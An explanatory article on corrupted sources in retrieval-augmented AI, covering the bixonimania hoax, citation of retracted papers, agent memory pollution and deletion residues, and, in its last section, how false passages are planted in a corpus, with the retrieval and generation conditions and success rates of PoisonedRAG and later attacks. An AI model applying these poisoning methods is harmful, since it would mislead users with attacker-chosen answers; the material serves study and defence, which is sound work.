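# Corrupted sources in retrieval-augmented AI: how to weigh, discount and withdraw them

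## How a corrupted source reaches an AI system's answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that the system fetches, when the question is asked, from a document collection or the open web. The collection is called the corpus, and a passage is a piece of a document that the system stores and fetches as a unit. Developers use RAG because it gives a model newer or more specialized material than its training data, and because the answer can cite its sources. However, faults in the fetched passages carry over into the answer. A corrupted source is a document whose claims nobody should rely on because it contains honest errors, is fraudulent, or was planted to mislead.

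In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review). At least one paper stated that it was made up, and the authors thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. By April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as an "intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. The published accounts do not establish whether those chatbots had looked the papers up or been trained on them.

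### One question, from corpus to citation

Suppose an eye clinic runs a RAG system over medical papers that include one of the hoax preprints, and a patient asks why their eyelids turn pink after long days at a screen. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into six stages: external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, context assembly, generation, and delivery of the response with any repair.

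Ingestion happens long before the patient turns up. The system collects documents, cuts each one into passages, and runs every passage through an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The index stores those vectors. When the question arrives, the same encoder converts it too, and the system picks the passages whose vectors lie closest. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write this step as

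$$R(q, D) = \mathrm{Top}_k \{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}$$

where *q* is the question, *D* the corpus, *D_i* one item in it, *E* the encoder, σ a similarity score such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and *k* the number of items to keep, often five or ten. Many systems then rerank: a slower model compares the question with each candidate and reorders the list. The system pastes the survivors into a prompt together with the question and some instructions *P*, and the language model *F* writes the answer, *y = F(q, R(q, D), P)*, with citations if the instructions ask for them.

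Neither formula accounts for whether a document is true. The preprint scores well because it is about pink eyelids and screens. Because the disease is invented, hardly any genuine papers use its name, so few can outrank the preprint when someone searches for it.

Poor sources can reach answers without a hoax. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) had five experts review answers from an Icelandic public service on the European Union. When the system searched the open web, 65 of 187 reviewed answers (35%) cited at least one source that an expert flagged, mostly as untrustworthy or irrelevant, although the prompt told the model to prefer reputable sites. An answer's fluency and relevance to the question did not indicate whether its sources were sound. When the service used a curated corpus of about 670 vetted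 articles instead, the experts' only complaint about sources was their age. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and a curated corpus goes out of date unless someone maintains it. Good Icelandic sources are scarce, so the 35% may not apply to English-language medicine.

A model may not catch the problem while reading. In a related test, Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, showed five models the original and the corrected wording of 59 passages of EU law and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. With a date on each version and a label marking the official correction, they chose it 93% of the time. The models could use information about which text applied, but could not infer it from the wording. A citation does not help much either, because it can link accurately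 to a worthless paper, as it would for the clinic's patient.

### What an agent adds

The system above searches once. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts that design with agents, in which the model controls when to search, what for and how. Deep-research products such as OpenAI Deep Research and Perplexity repeat a loop that *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize. An early mistake therefore affects the later searches. An agent that finds the word "bixonimania" in its first search will probably search for it next, and everything it then finds will be the hoax or something that repeats it.

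Agents also keep notes. *SoK* (2026) describes short-term memory as the growing text of what the agent has fetched, done and written so far in the current task. Long-term memory is a store that outlasts the session. The agent writes some of its contents and searches it much as a RAG system searches a corpus.

Material that no one asked for can reach an answer through an agent's long-term memory. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) tracked posts that agents encountered during background runs, without the user's awareness. Once routine note-saving had moved this content into long-term memory, it could shape answers in a new session. On average, it did so in 17.8% to 75.6% of trials, depending on how the agent was prompted to save.

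A corrupted claim gains influence when an agent repeats it in new notes. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, compared agents that only retrieved an old claim six times with agents that also wrote a new note after each retrieval. Retrieval alone changed almost nothing. Writing notes gave the old claim many more places in the search results, in all four memory systems they tried, and the new notes then crowded out a verified correction. They write that "several records can be one piece of evidence", so a system that counts records will mistake copies of one claim for independent support.

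Sources can become corrupted without an attacker. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), the agent itself wrote every false record after the starting step, in good faith, from what it had read, and the share of false records in the store still reached 99%. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed memories through repeated rewriting and found growing drift in when an event was said to have taken place and in whether it was described as planned, uncertain or done. Its authors call the trend descriptive because other conditions also changed between rounds.

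### Kinds of corruption, and the evidence for each

Honest error is likely to be the best-documented kind of corruption. A publisher may issue a correction, which fixes a flaw and leaves the rest of the paper standing, or a retraction, a formal notice that nobody should rely on the paper any longer. Oppenlaender (2026) explains in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* that a retracted paper normally stays online with a changed title and a watermark, and that publishers more rarely remove it. A system that copied the paper before the notice therefore holds an unmarked version, and somebody has to look up the notice separately. Retraction Watch, a public database now held by the registration agency Crossref, lists retractions under 111 reason codes.

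Fabricated research gets the same kind of notice, usually after the paper has circulated for a while. It includes the output of paper mills, businesses that produce fake manuscripts and sell places on the author list. Before a notice appears, a system may find signs of fabrication, such as manipulated images or the odd machine-made paraphrases that mills use to evade plagiarism checks.

The difference between error and fraud matters because an invented dataset puts all of an author's papers in doubt, while an honest mistake reveals little about the others. Retraction notices often don't make this distinction. In *Retractions of publications in radiomics*, 11 of 20 notices used standard text that did not specify whether the cause was misconduct or error. Builders can't rely on typical shares either, because these vary widely. Honest error accounts for 21.5% of cases in *Characteristics of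 retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* and 6.1% in *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*. In the nursing data, leaving out one publisher's mass retraction lowers the share of misconduct from 87.3% to 66.9%. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* points out that some retractions follow from a publisher's mistake and do not reflect on the authors at all. A sensible system acts on the notice without waiting for a reason, and uses the reason if one is available.

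Poisoning means placing text in a corpus so that an AI system retrieves it and gives an answer the attacker chose. In experiments it often succeeds, and it can take very little effort. Einarsson and colleagues mention a journalist who put a false claim on a personal page and saw AI assistants repeat it within a day. Planted text isn't labeled as such, so a system has to judge a document by its text, the other search results it appears with, and any available provenance, which is the record of where the document came from and what was done to it. The text itself is weak evidence. Xu and colleagues observe that poisoned passages increasingly read well and fit the corpus, whereas many filters look for passages that stand out. They also count 42 studies that mainly attack the corpus before retrieval, but only 4 defense studies that mainly protect it at that stage.

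The last kind is work that looks sound but takes a premise from one of the other kinds of corrupted source. Its authors may be honest and its methods fine. For example, a peer-reviewed paper cited bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she believes this made the disease look more real to the chatbots (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*). The evidence of corruption lies in the citation and the status of the cited source, so a check of the citing paper alone may find nothing wrong.

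### Where the content survives after deletion

Deleting a corrupted document does not remove what was derived from it, such as a summary, a stored memory, a cached answer or a later paper. A builder has six places to check: the index, caches, summaries, agent memory, the model's weights, and answers already delivered.

The index is the most reliable of these. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, deleted records in 270 trials across five search backends, and no deleted record came back. They also report that deletion leaves a lasting trace, because the average position of the top five results moved further after they deleted a target record than after they deleted a neighboring one. This comparison is weak because the target had been the first result and the neighbor was outside the top five, so removing the target changes the top five by itself. The shift also persisted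 after a full rebuild of the index, which should have removed any real trace.

Caches and summaries are more troublesome. Some systems build a graph of people, things and facts from many documents and have a model summarize its parts. *Lightfoot* (Allu, 2026) points out that nobody can separate such a summary into what each source contributed. Of 17 open-source frameworks of this type, Allu found five that let users delete a document, and none that documents or tests whether the resulting graph matches one that never contained it. Stored extractions and query logs need purging too. Tran and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a Microsoft Copilot workflow exposed content from a confidential document that its owners believed was deleted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls forgetting the least-measured part of the memory stack and warns that a task can succeed while a deleted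 fact still affects the answer.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) corrected a false fact in an agent's memory but left in place the conclusion the agent had earlier drawn from it. Accuracy on 462 later questions was 90.7%, and it rose to 99.6% when they also removed the stale conclusion. The test used invented entities and yes-or-no facts, so the size of the gap is specific to it, but the mechanism is general.

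Deleting a paper from the corpus does not change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific text for training, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, 79% of them with no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. A paper's presence in a dataset does not prove that it influences answers, and Gracia's one test of that link, on EU law, detected no effect. However, models cannot be relied on to recognise retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, found that three models working offline missed the retraction in over 80% of cases.

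Answers already delivered are the hardest to correct because they remain in emails, slides and patients' memories. An operator who kept no log of which sources the system used for each answer cannot tell whom to warn.

### Four responses

A system can do four things about a source, and they differ mainly in how far back they reach.

| Response | What the system does | Effect on dependants |
|---|---|---|
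| Weigh | Decides how much a source counts, for every source, before any suspicion arises | None |
| Discount | Gives a source less weight without excluding it | Stored material stays as it was |
| Exclude | Keeps a source out of what the model reads from now on | Stored material stays as it was |
| Withdraw | Removes the source's support and rechecks everything that used it | The system keeps, rewrites or drops each one |

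Discounting suits a doubtful source. An unreviewed preprint, for example, can still appear in an answer with a warning, so long as the answer does not rest on it alone. Exclusion suits a source the system has never used, such as a planted page that a filter catches first. Once a source has fed summaries and memories, excluding it leaves stale conclusions in place, as in the experiment by Chae and colleagues. Withdrawing the source addresses this by rechecking the material that depends on it. Rechecking need not mean deleting all of that material, since only about a quarter of the memories downstream of a corrected fact in the same experiment were wrong.

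Here, "withdrawal" always means the system's own act of withdrawing a source. Publishers use the word for an author's request to pull a paper before publication.

### Withdrawing support is different from denying the claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives the example of a woman who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend then tells her that the book is a historical novel. She should no longer believe, on the basis of the book, that Cleopatra had a child, but she shouldn't conclude that Cleopatra was childless, since a novel is no evidence for that either. Later, a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. She can believe that again, but she still has no reason to believe that Cleopatra had a son or that she had a daughter, because the new source supports neither claim. A system that restored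 all its old records in response to the new source would wrongly bring back both claims.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits John Pollock with the distinction between undercutting and rebutting defeaters. An undercutting defeater gives grounds to doubt that the evidence supports a conclusion, while a rebutting defeater gives grounds to believe the conclusion is false. Most retractions are undercutting defeaters. If a journal retracts a trial of a blood-pressure drug because its authors invented the data, the trial no longer shows that the drug works, but it doesn't show that the drug fails either. If two independent trials still support the system's answer, the system should keep the answer and cite them. If none remain, it should report that it has no reliable source on the question. To say that the drug does not work, it would need separate evidence,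 such as a large trial that finds no effect.

Bixonimania is the less common case where denial is right. Because its inventor has publicly stated that she made it up, the system can tell the patient that the disease does not exist, and it can retrieve and cite her statement. The disappearance of the preprints alone would not have justified that answer.

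## What happens in science after a paper is retracted

Publishers announce retractions and citation indexes show which papers cite which, so researchers can measure what happens to a claim after the paper behind it is retracted. Use of the paper falls but does not stop, and most of the work built on it is left unchanged. This matters for a RAG system partly because the system retrieves from the same literature. Material that depends on the system's sources can also stay in use after a source is withdrawn, much as a clinical guideline can stay in use after a trial it relied on is retracted.

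### Citations after the notice

In *Retracted, but still cited*, Thornhill (2026) matched the retractions in the Retraction Watch database with OpenCitations, a public index of citations. The index held 979,533 citations to 46,425 retracted papers. Of the citations with a usable date, 323,756 (33.4%) came after the retraction, by a median of 614 days.

The share depends heavily on where one draws the line between before and after. Thornhill took five rules from published studies and applied them to the same data:

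| What counts as "after" | Citations | Share of dated citations |
|---|---|---|
| Citing year is the retraction year or later | 436,223 | 45.0% |
| Citing date is later than the retraction date | 323,756 | 33.4% |
| Citing year is later than the retraction year | 272,082 | 28.1% |
| Citing date is more than 365 days after the retraction date | 207,410 | 21.4% |
| Citing year is more than one year after the retraction year | 180,885 | 18.7% |

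The stricter rules make sense because a paper takes months to get from submission to print. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, quote a median of 224 days for medical journals. A tenth of Thornhill's post-retraction citations appeared within 76 days of the retraction, and their authors had probably finished writing before it happened. The 365-day rule removes most such cases and still leaves about a fifth of all dated citations. That is probably the fairest single figure for authors who could have known. (All of these counts cover retractions only. The database also lists other kinds of notice, which would raise the total by more than a third if someone left them in.)

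Some human authors cite a retracted paper without noting the retraction because it happened after they submitted their manuscript. That delay does not excuse the same omission by a RAG system, which can look up a paper's status in the seconds before it answers. The system therefore has to check the status when the user asks the question, as well as when the paper enters the corpus.

Most of the papers in these counts are obscure. The median retracted paper received three citations after its retraction, and two thirds received five or fewer. The best-known retracted paper is therefore a poor guide to the rest. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and coauthors published a paper in *The Lancet* that purported to link the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine to autism, and the journal retracted it in 2010. The paper accounts for less than half a percent of the post-retraction citations in Thornhill's data. Suelzer,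 Deal and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, read 1,153 works that cite it and classed 72.7% as negative and 8.2% as affirmative. Of the 61 citing works from 2018, 54 mentioned a retraction.

Readers generally seem to get better warning when a retracted paper is prominent. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, found that highly cited papers lose more citations after retraction and that their retractions attract more attention online. A builder who blocks only a short list of notorious papers would therefore cover the cases where warnings already work best. The system has to check every document against the full list of retractions.

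### Whether citing authors mention the retraction

Hsiao and Schneider also looked at how authors cite retracted papers. They took biomedical articles from an open-access collection and extracted every sentence or table cell that cited a retracted paper. Of these, 13,252 came from articles published after the year of the retraction. They searched in and around each one for words such as "retract" and "withdraw" and for citations of the retraction notice, then read the hits by hand. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The citations appeared in much the same parts of articles before and after retraction, which Hsiao and Schneider take to mean that authors kept citing the papers for the same purposes.

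A keyword search can miss an acknowledgment in unusual wording, so the true figure may be a little higher. Most of the earlier studies they list found similar rates, but two studies of retracted Covid-19 papers found 38% and 48%, which again suggests that notorious retractions are acknowledged more often.

The same problem exists outside journals. According to *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025), 71.6% of Wikipedia's citations to retracted papers were problematic. That figure consists of 51.5% that editors had added before the retraction became known and 20.1% that they added afterwards without an adequate warning.

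A system that retrieves one of these citing articles therefore gets the retracted claim, usually without any warning. As with the paper that cited bixonimania, the system also has to look up the works that the passage cites. But it shouldn't block every passage with a retracted reference. In Wakefield's case, that would remove hundreds of criticisms of the paper to catch 94 endorsements.

### How much retraction reduces use

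Retraction greatly reduces how often a paper is cited. Citations to an ordinary paper rise for a few years and then decline, so a fall after retraction could just be aging. To account for this, Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, matched over 3,000 retracted papers with unretracted papers from the same journal and year. Citations to the retracted papers fell from 4.85 per year before retraction to 1.93 per year after it, while citations to the matched papers rose from 3.88 to 4.73 over the same periods. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) reports a similar drop among 11,788 retracted papers. They received about 1.3 times as many citations as their matches in each of the five years before the retraction year, 0.66 times as many in the year after it, and 0.47 times as many in the year after that.

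These results are compatible with Thornhill's, because a paper can lose 60% of its yearly citations and still be cited many times over the following decade.

However, the fall in new citations helps a RAG system less than one might expect, because its corpus also holds old papers. About 645,000 of the dated citations in Thornhill's data came on or before the day of the retraction, and the papers that contain them still present the claim as good unless somebody has corrected them. Similarity search will fetch a citing paper from 2012 as readily as one from 2026. The system therefore needs a way to find the stored passages that rest on the retracted paper.

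A notice may also come too late to affect how often a paper is cited. In 2019, four researchers sent journals a long list of concerns about 172 clinical trial papers by Zatollah Asemi, a nutrition researcher at Kashan University of Medical Sciences in Iran. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes the same researchers' 2026 preprint on what followed. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, issued expressions of concern (formal warnings that stop short of retraction) for 38, attached other notices to 41, and done nothing about 70. The notices came an average of five years after publication. Citations to papers with and without notices peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, then declined at similar rates. The researchers found little evidence that any type of notice meaningfully changed citation rates.

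Jodi Schneider, who coauthored the study of citation sentences above, doubts that this case generalizes. The preprint's authors reply that the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. The case includes only 23 retractions, so it cannot outweigh evidence from thousands of matched pairs, but it may show what happens when a notice arrives around the peak of a paper's citations. Kühberger and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that papers retracted within two years of publication went on to receive 70% fewer citations than their matches, compared with 52% fewer for papers retracted later.

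Retraction is normally slow. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives a mean time from publication to retraction of about 34 months. Builders should therefore assume that a fraudulent paper will have been in the corpus for years, and used in answers and summaries, before anyone announces that it is bad. The system has to keep records that go back that far. It also makes sense to discount a paper as soon as an expression of concern appears, since the final decision may take a long time. Planted web pages have no publisher to issue a notice, so the system has to find other grounds for suspecting them.

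### What happens when someone tells the authors

If people cite retracted papers because they don't know about the retraction, telling them should reduce those citations. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, tested this with RetractoBot, a program that emails authors who have cited a retracted paper. They randomly split 15,921 retracted articles into two groups. In January and February 2024, the program delivered 246,749 emails about articles in one group and sent none about the other. The researchers waited three months after the last email, so that papers already in press could come out, and then counted citations for a year.

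The emails had no significant effect on the mean citation rate (difference −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041). Yet 80.6% of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question had not known about any of the retractions that the email reported.

One possible reason for the null result is that the emails went only to people who had already cited an article, while many of its future citations may come from people who hadn't. DeVito and colleagues also suggest that reference-management software, which increasingly flags retractions, may already be having an effect. Its warnings would reach both groups, leaving less for an email to add.

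A smaller trial tested whether authors would correct work they had already published, which is closer to what a system must do with material that depends on a withdrawn source. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues found 88 reviews and guidelines that cited as evidence one or more of 27 retracted osteoporosis and neurology trials, all from one research group. They judged that the findings of 45 would probably change without the retracted trials, 39 of them substantially. Two of the 88 had already been corrected before the team sent any emails. For the other 86, the team emailed the authors, up to three times if nobody replied, and in half the cases copied in the journal's editor.

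They got replies about 44 of the 86 publications. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, while also writing to the editor made no clear difference. One year later, only nine publications had a correction. Neither the number of people contacted nor the size of the likely change affected whether a correction appeared. Mo and colleagues cite a comparable rate for systematic reviews more widely, 5% of which were corrected after a retraction.

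In this trial, half the authors replied, but few corrected anything. Avenell and colleagues conclude that publications with retracted citations should carry a mark until their authors resolve the concern. A RAG system could do the same by marking everything that used a source as soon as its retraction arrives, and keeping each mark until a recheck clears it. Sending someone an alert should not count as dealing with the problem.

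An operator has one advantage over a journal, because it can change its own summaries and cached answers without asking anyone. It can't change published reviews, though, and most of those that used a retracted trial will never carry a correction. The system therefore has to attach its own warning to these reviews instead of waiting for the journal to do it.

### From retracted trials to clinical guidelines

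In a systematic review, researchers gather all the studies they can find on a question and often combine the results into a single estimate through a meta-analysis. These estimates rank among the best evidence in medicine, so a bad trial can do more harm when it is included in a meta-analysis than when a paper cites it in passing.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, report on a project called VITALITY. They started with 1,330 retracted randomized trials and found that 847 systematic reviews had pooled data from 312 of them. They then rebuilt 3,902 meta-analyses from the reported data, confirmed that each matched the published result, and reran them without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect reversed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, statistical significance changed in 16.0%, and the size of the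 effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. About four in five kept both their direction and their significance.

One review in the study had compared droperidol with granisetron for nausea after surgery. Across all 19 trials, nausea was 36% more likely with droperidol. Removing the retracted trials left three, which showed no clear difference between the drugs. The same review had pooled eight trials on whether droperidol causes dizziness. All eight had been retracted, so no evidence on that question remained. Retractions left no trials at all in 5.0% of the affected meta-analyses.

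Small meta-analyses suffer most, and the arithmetic shows why. In the simplest method, the pooled estimate is a weighted average,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where θ_i is the result of trial *i* and *w_i* is its weight, which is larger for more precise trials. If trial *j* holds a share *p* of the total weight, removing it moves the estimate by

$$\hat\theta_{-j} - \hat\theta = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(\hat\theta - \theta_j)$$

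With *k* trials of equal weight, the fraction in front is 1/(*k* − 1), so it is one half for three trials and one nineteenth for twenty. Suppose the honest trials of a blood-pressure drug show an average fall of 1 point and a fabricated trial reports a fall of 10. The fabricated trial raises the pooled estimate to 4 if there are two honest trials, but only to 1.45 if there are nineteen. Removing a trial also widens the margin of error, by 22% when there were three trials and by 3% when there were twenty, so a result can lose its significance even if the estimate hardly changes.

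The data support this. The odds that the effect would change direction were 2.63 times as high for meta-analyses of 10 studies as for those of 20 or more. Estimates of harms reversed more often than estimates of benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), which Xu, Fan and colleagues attribute to harms being rarer and reported in fewer studies.

It is less clear how much of the damage is due to the bad data itself. The study did not compare its results with the effect of removing a sound trial at random. The direction of the result reversed almost as often when the trials had been retracted for reasons other than data problems (8.0% against 8.5%), so part of the effect may come from the fragility of small pools. Avenell and colleagues also mention an earlier study of 50 meta-analyses which found that retractions had little influence. This matters for judging how badly fraud has distorted medicine, but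 less for a system that has lost a source, since its conclusion has to rest on the remaining sources either way.

VITALITY identified 68 reviews with substantially changed conclusions and 157 guideline documents that used evidence from these reviews. Using such a review does not necessarily make a guideline bad. For example, a guideline on nausea after surgery drew on the droperidol review but did not use its comparison of the two drugs for nausea. The count may also miss affected guidelines, because the search covered only those in English and left out any that had used a retracted trial directly.

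In 324 of the 847 reviews (38.3%), the first retraction came before the review was published, so a status check could have caught it. The other 523 reviews were published before any of their trials had been retracted, so no check at the time of writing would have found a retraction. A retrieval system therefore needs to check sources when it adds them and keep checking them afterwards.

A RAG answer is like a small meta-analysis, as it typically draws on five or ten passages and one of them can have a large effect on the result. After withdrawing a source, the system should regenerate the answer from the remaining ones and tell the user if few are left. The formula above doesn't apply here, because a language model does not assign each passage a weight that anyone can read off. The direct way to find out how much a passage mattered is to generate the answer again without it.

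Retracted findings can also spread through papers that don't cite the retracted work. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study that followed one retracted paper through two generations of citations. Researchers found 161 citations to papers that had described its methods or results, and 23 of those relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. Searching the reference lists for retracted work would have missed all 23. To find them, a system has to trace citations at least two steps back from the passage it retrieved.

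### How citation alone can create authority

A claim can gain more authority than its evidence deserves even if nobody retracts a paper. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the medical literature. The belief is that patients' muscle fibers produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures them. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discuss the claim and the 675 citations between them that bear on it.

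The experimental evidence was mixed. Four heavily cited papers from the same laboratory supported the claim, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers weakened or contradicted it. In three of these, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibers in 28 of them. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to this experimental work, an imbalance Greenberg calls citation bias.

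Review articles and other papers without any data on the question then cited the supportive experiments, and later papers cited the reviews, a process he calls amplification. This quickly multiplies the chains of citation. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, there are fourteen citations but forty paths from a paper to an experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553, while the critical view had 28 paths at the end of the period. Four reviews from one research group lay on 95% of all paths.

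Some of the cited papers did not support the claims they were cited for. One paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, but a later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting this claim about timing, nine of them to papers that did not address it. Another experimental paper reported none of the relevant proteins in three of its five patients, yet three articles cited it as confirmation. Ten years later, those three citations had led to 7,848 supportive citation paths.

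This is one belief in one specialty, and Greenberg picked it because it matters for patients. He studied how the belief spread and did not test whether it is true. Sorting citations into supportive and critical takes judgment, and a second researcher checked only 17% of the papers. The mechanism doesn't depend on those details, though, and it matters directly for how a system ranks its sources. Greenberg measured authority with the kind of algorithm that many search engines use to rank web pages, and the top ten papers all endorsed the claim. When he altered the network so that supportive statements also acknowledged the critical evidence, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too.

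A system that ranks papers by citation count would reproduce the original distortion. It should instead count separate datasets, which here would have reduced the four supportive papers to perhaps three. It should also open the cited work to check that it makes the claim with the same confidence. And it should search specifically for evidence against the claim, since following citations from the supportive papers would rarely have led to any.

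Greenberg could map the belief because scientists have to cite their sources. Experiments by Li and colleagues showed that an agent that rewrites its own notes can amplify a claim in the same way. However, the agent's notes contain no references unless the builder makes the agent record them.

### Which citations carry the argument

Following every chain of citations from a retracted paper would produce an enormous list of papers, most of them unaffected. A paper can cite a retracted one as background or to criticize it, and its own findings may be fine. In *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework*, Fu and Schneider offer a way to separate such papers from those whose findings are at risk. They define a keystone statement as any statement whose unreliability threatens the argument for one of a paper's main findings, and a keystone citation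 as one that supports such a statement.

Fu and Schneider add two distinctions that help to judge the risk. The first is whether the author cites one work for the statement or several, because losing one of several may leave enough support. The second is whether the support comes from the cited paper's own main findings or from a point it repeats from another work, which they call pass-through support. In the latter case, a retraction of the cited paper matters less than a retraction of the work it draws on.

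Fu and Schneider's test case was a published procedure for working out the structure of a molecule by computer. One of its scripts gave different results on different operating systems because they sort files in different orders. The chemists who discovered this named ten recent papers as affected. Fu and Schneider went through the ten and concluded that six were not. Three had cited the procedure only to justify a standard curve fit, two had used an earlier step that the fault didn't touch, and one had mentioned it as an example of past success. The other four might be wrong, depending on which computer their authors had used. The papers didn't include that information, so only their authors could settle the question.

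Ten papers is a small sample, and the analysis needed a chemist. In *How does a piece of unreliable code impact its citing publications?*, Zheng, Fu and Schneider later reduced the analysis to two questions: whether the citing authors showed that they knew about the fault and, if not, whether they used the procedure to support their main contribution. A paper is at risk only if the first answer is no and the second is yes. Someone without chemistry training could answer both questions by looking for particular words and references, although an expert still had to work out what to look for.

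The position of a citation in a new source gives a rough first guess at whether the source depends on the retracted paper. Fu, Schneider and Blake, in *Finding Keystone Citations for Constructing Validity Chains among Research Papers*, found that citations in sentences about methods or results were likely to be keystones for a paper's methods. In Hsiao and Schneider's data, only about 14% of post-retraction citations were in sections identified as methods or results. The share of keystone citations may well be higher, because around a fifth of the citations were in sections that the researchers could not classify, and a discussion section can also contain a keystone. Still, the data suggest that most papers that cite a retracted paper do not depend on it.

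Meta-analyses are the exception, because every study in the pooled estimate is part of the argument. If one is retracted, somebody should redo the calculation. The Committee on Publication Ethics, an industry body, warns in its guidance that reviews which relied on a retracted article may need correction or retraction themselves.

An AI system should record how it used each source, not just that it used it. If a trial is retracted, the system can then delete a passing mention of it from a stored summary and keep the rest, but it must remove any conclusion that came from that trial alone. The record also lets the system recheck the summaries that rely most on the trial first. Fu and Schneider recommend that flags stay on papers until someone has checked their conclusions, and the same rule would suit summaries that haven't been rechecked yet.

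Keystones are harder to identify in a language model's answer than in the scientific papers that Fu and Schneider considered. A paper sets out its argument, so a reader can see which citations it depends on. A language model may cite a passage that had no influence on its answer, or draw on one that it doesn't cite. The list of sources under an answer is therefore only a first guess at its keystones, and the system should record every passage that the model was given.

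## How false documents are planted in a corpus

Unlike a retracted paper, planted text has no publisher to warn people about it, and its author can write it to suit the retrieval system. The modern study of such attacks begins with *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which sets out what a planted passage must do to change an answer.

### The two conditions

The attacker chooses a question and a false answer to it, for example "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The system then has to retrieve the planted passage when someone asks that question. In the notation used earlier for retrieval, a single planted passage *p* reaches the model if fewer than *k* genuine passages score higher than it does:

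$$\bigl|\{\,i : \sigma(E(q),E(D_i)) > \sigma(E(q),E(p))\,\}\bigr| < k$$

The passage must also lead the model to give the attacker's answer *a*. Zou and colleagues require the model to give this answer when the passage is the only one in the prompt, that is, *F(q, {p}, P) = a*. The prompt will normally contain other passages too, so meeting this condition makes success likely but doesn't guarantee it.

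Only good passages on the same question can push a planted passage out of the top results, so the first condition does not depend on the size of the corpus. Adding a million papers on soil chemistry would not push a planted passage about pink eyelids out of the eye clinic's top five.

Planted passages succeed most often when they are both likely to be retrieved and likely to make the system give the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The system retrieved planted copies of the question itself every time, but gave the attacker's answer in only 3% of cases. Persuasive false text that was not adapted for retrieval made up about half of the retrieved passages and succeeded 69% of the time. Passages that met both conditions succeeded 97% of the time.

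On a second question set, HotpotQA, the false text needed no adapting. The retriever found nearly all of it, and the attack succeeded on every question. An ordinary false article that keeps to its subject can therefore be retrieved even if its author knows nothing about retrieval.

### From five passages to one

PoisonedRAG tested 100 questions on each of three corpora, the largest of which held 8.8 million texts, and planted five passages per question. With PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. The attacker could not see the corpus or query the system, and knowing how the retriever worked made little difference to the success rate.

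These figures come from a setting that favors the attacker. The system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so nearly all the retrieved text was false and the model seldom received a true passage alongside the planted ones. When the system retrieved more than five, genuine passages filled the extra places and the attack's success rate fell.

Later researchers studied attacks that plant only a single document. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents one called AuthChain, which also works on questions whose answers combine several facts. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), Lu, Li and colleagues compared five attacks under a limit of one planted passage per question. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions dropped to 30% to 46%, depending on the model, while their own attack reached 86% to 91%.

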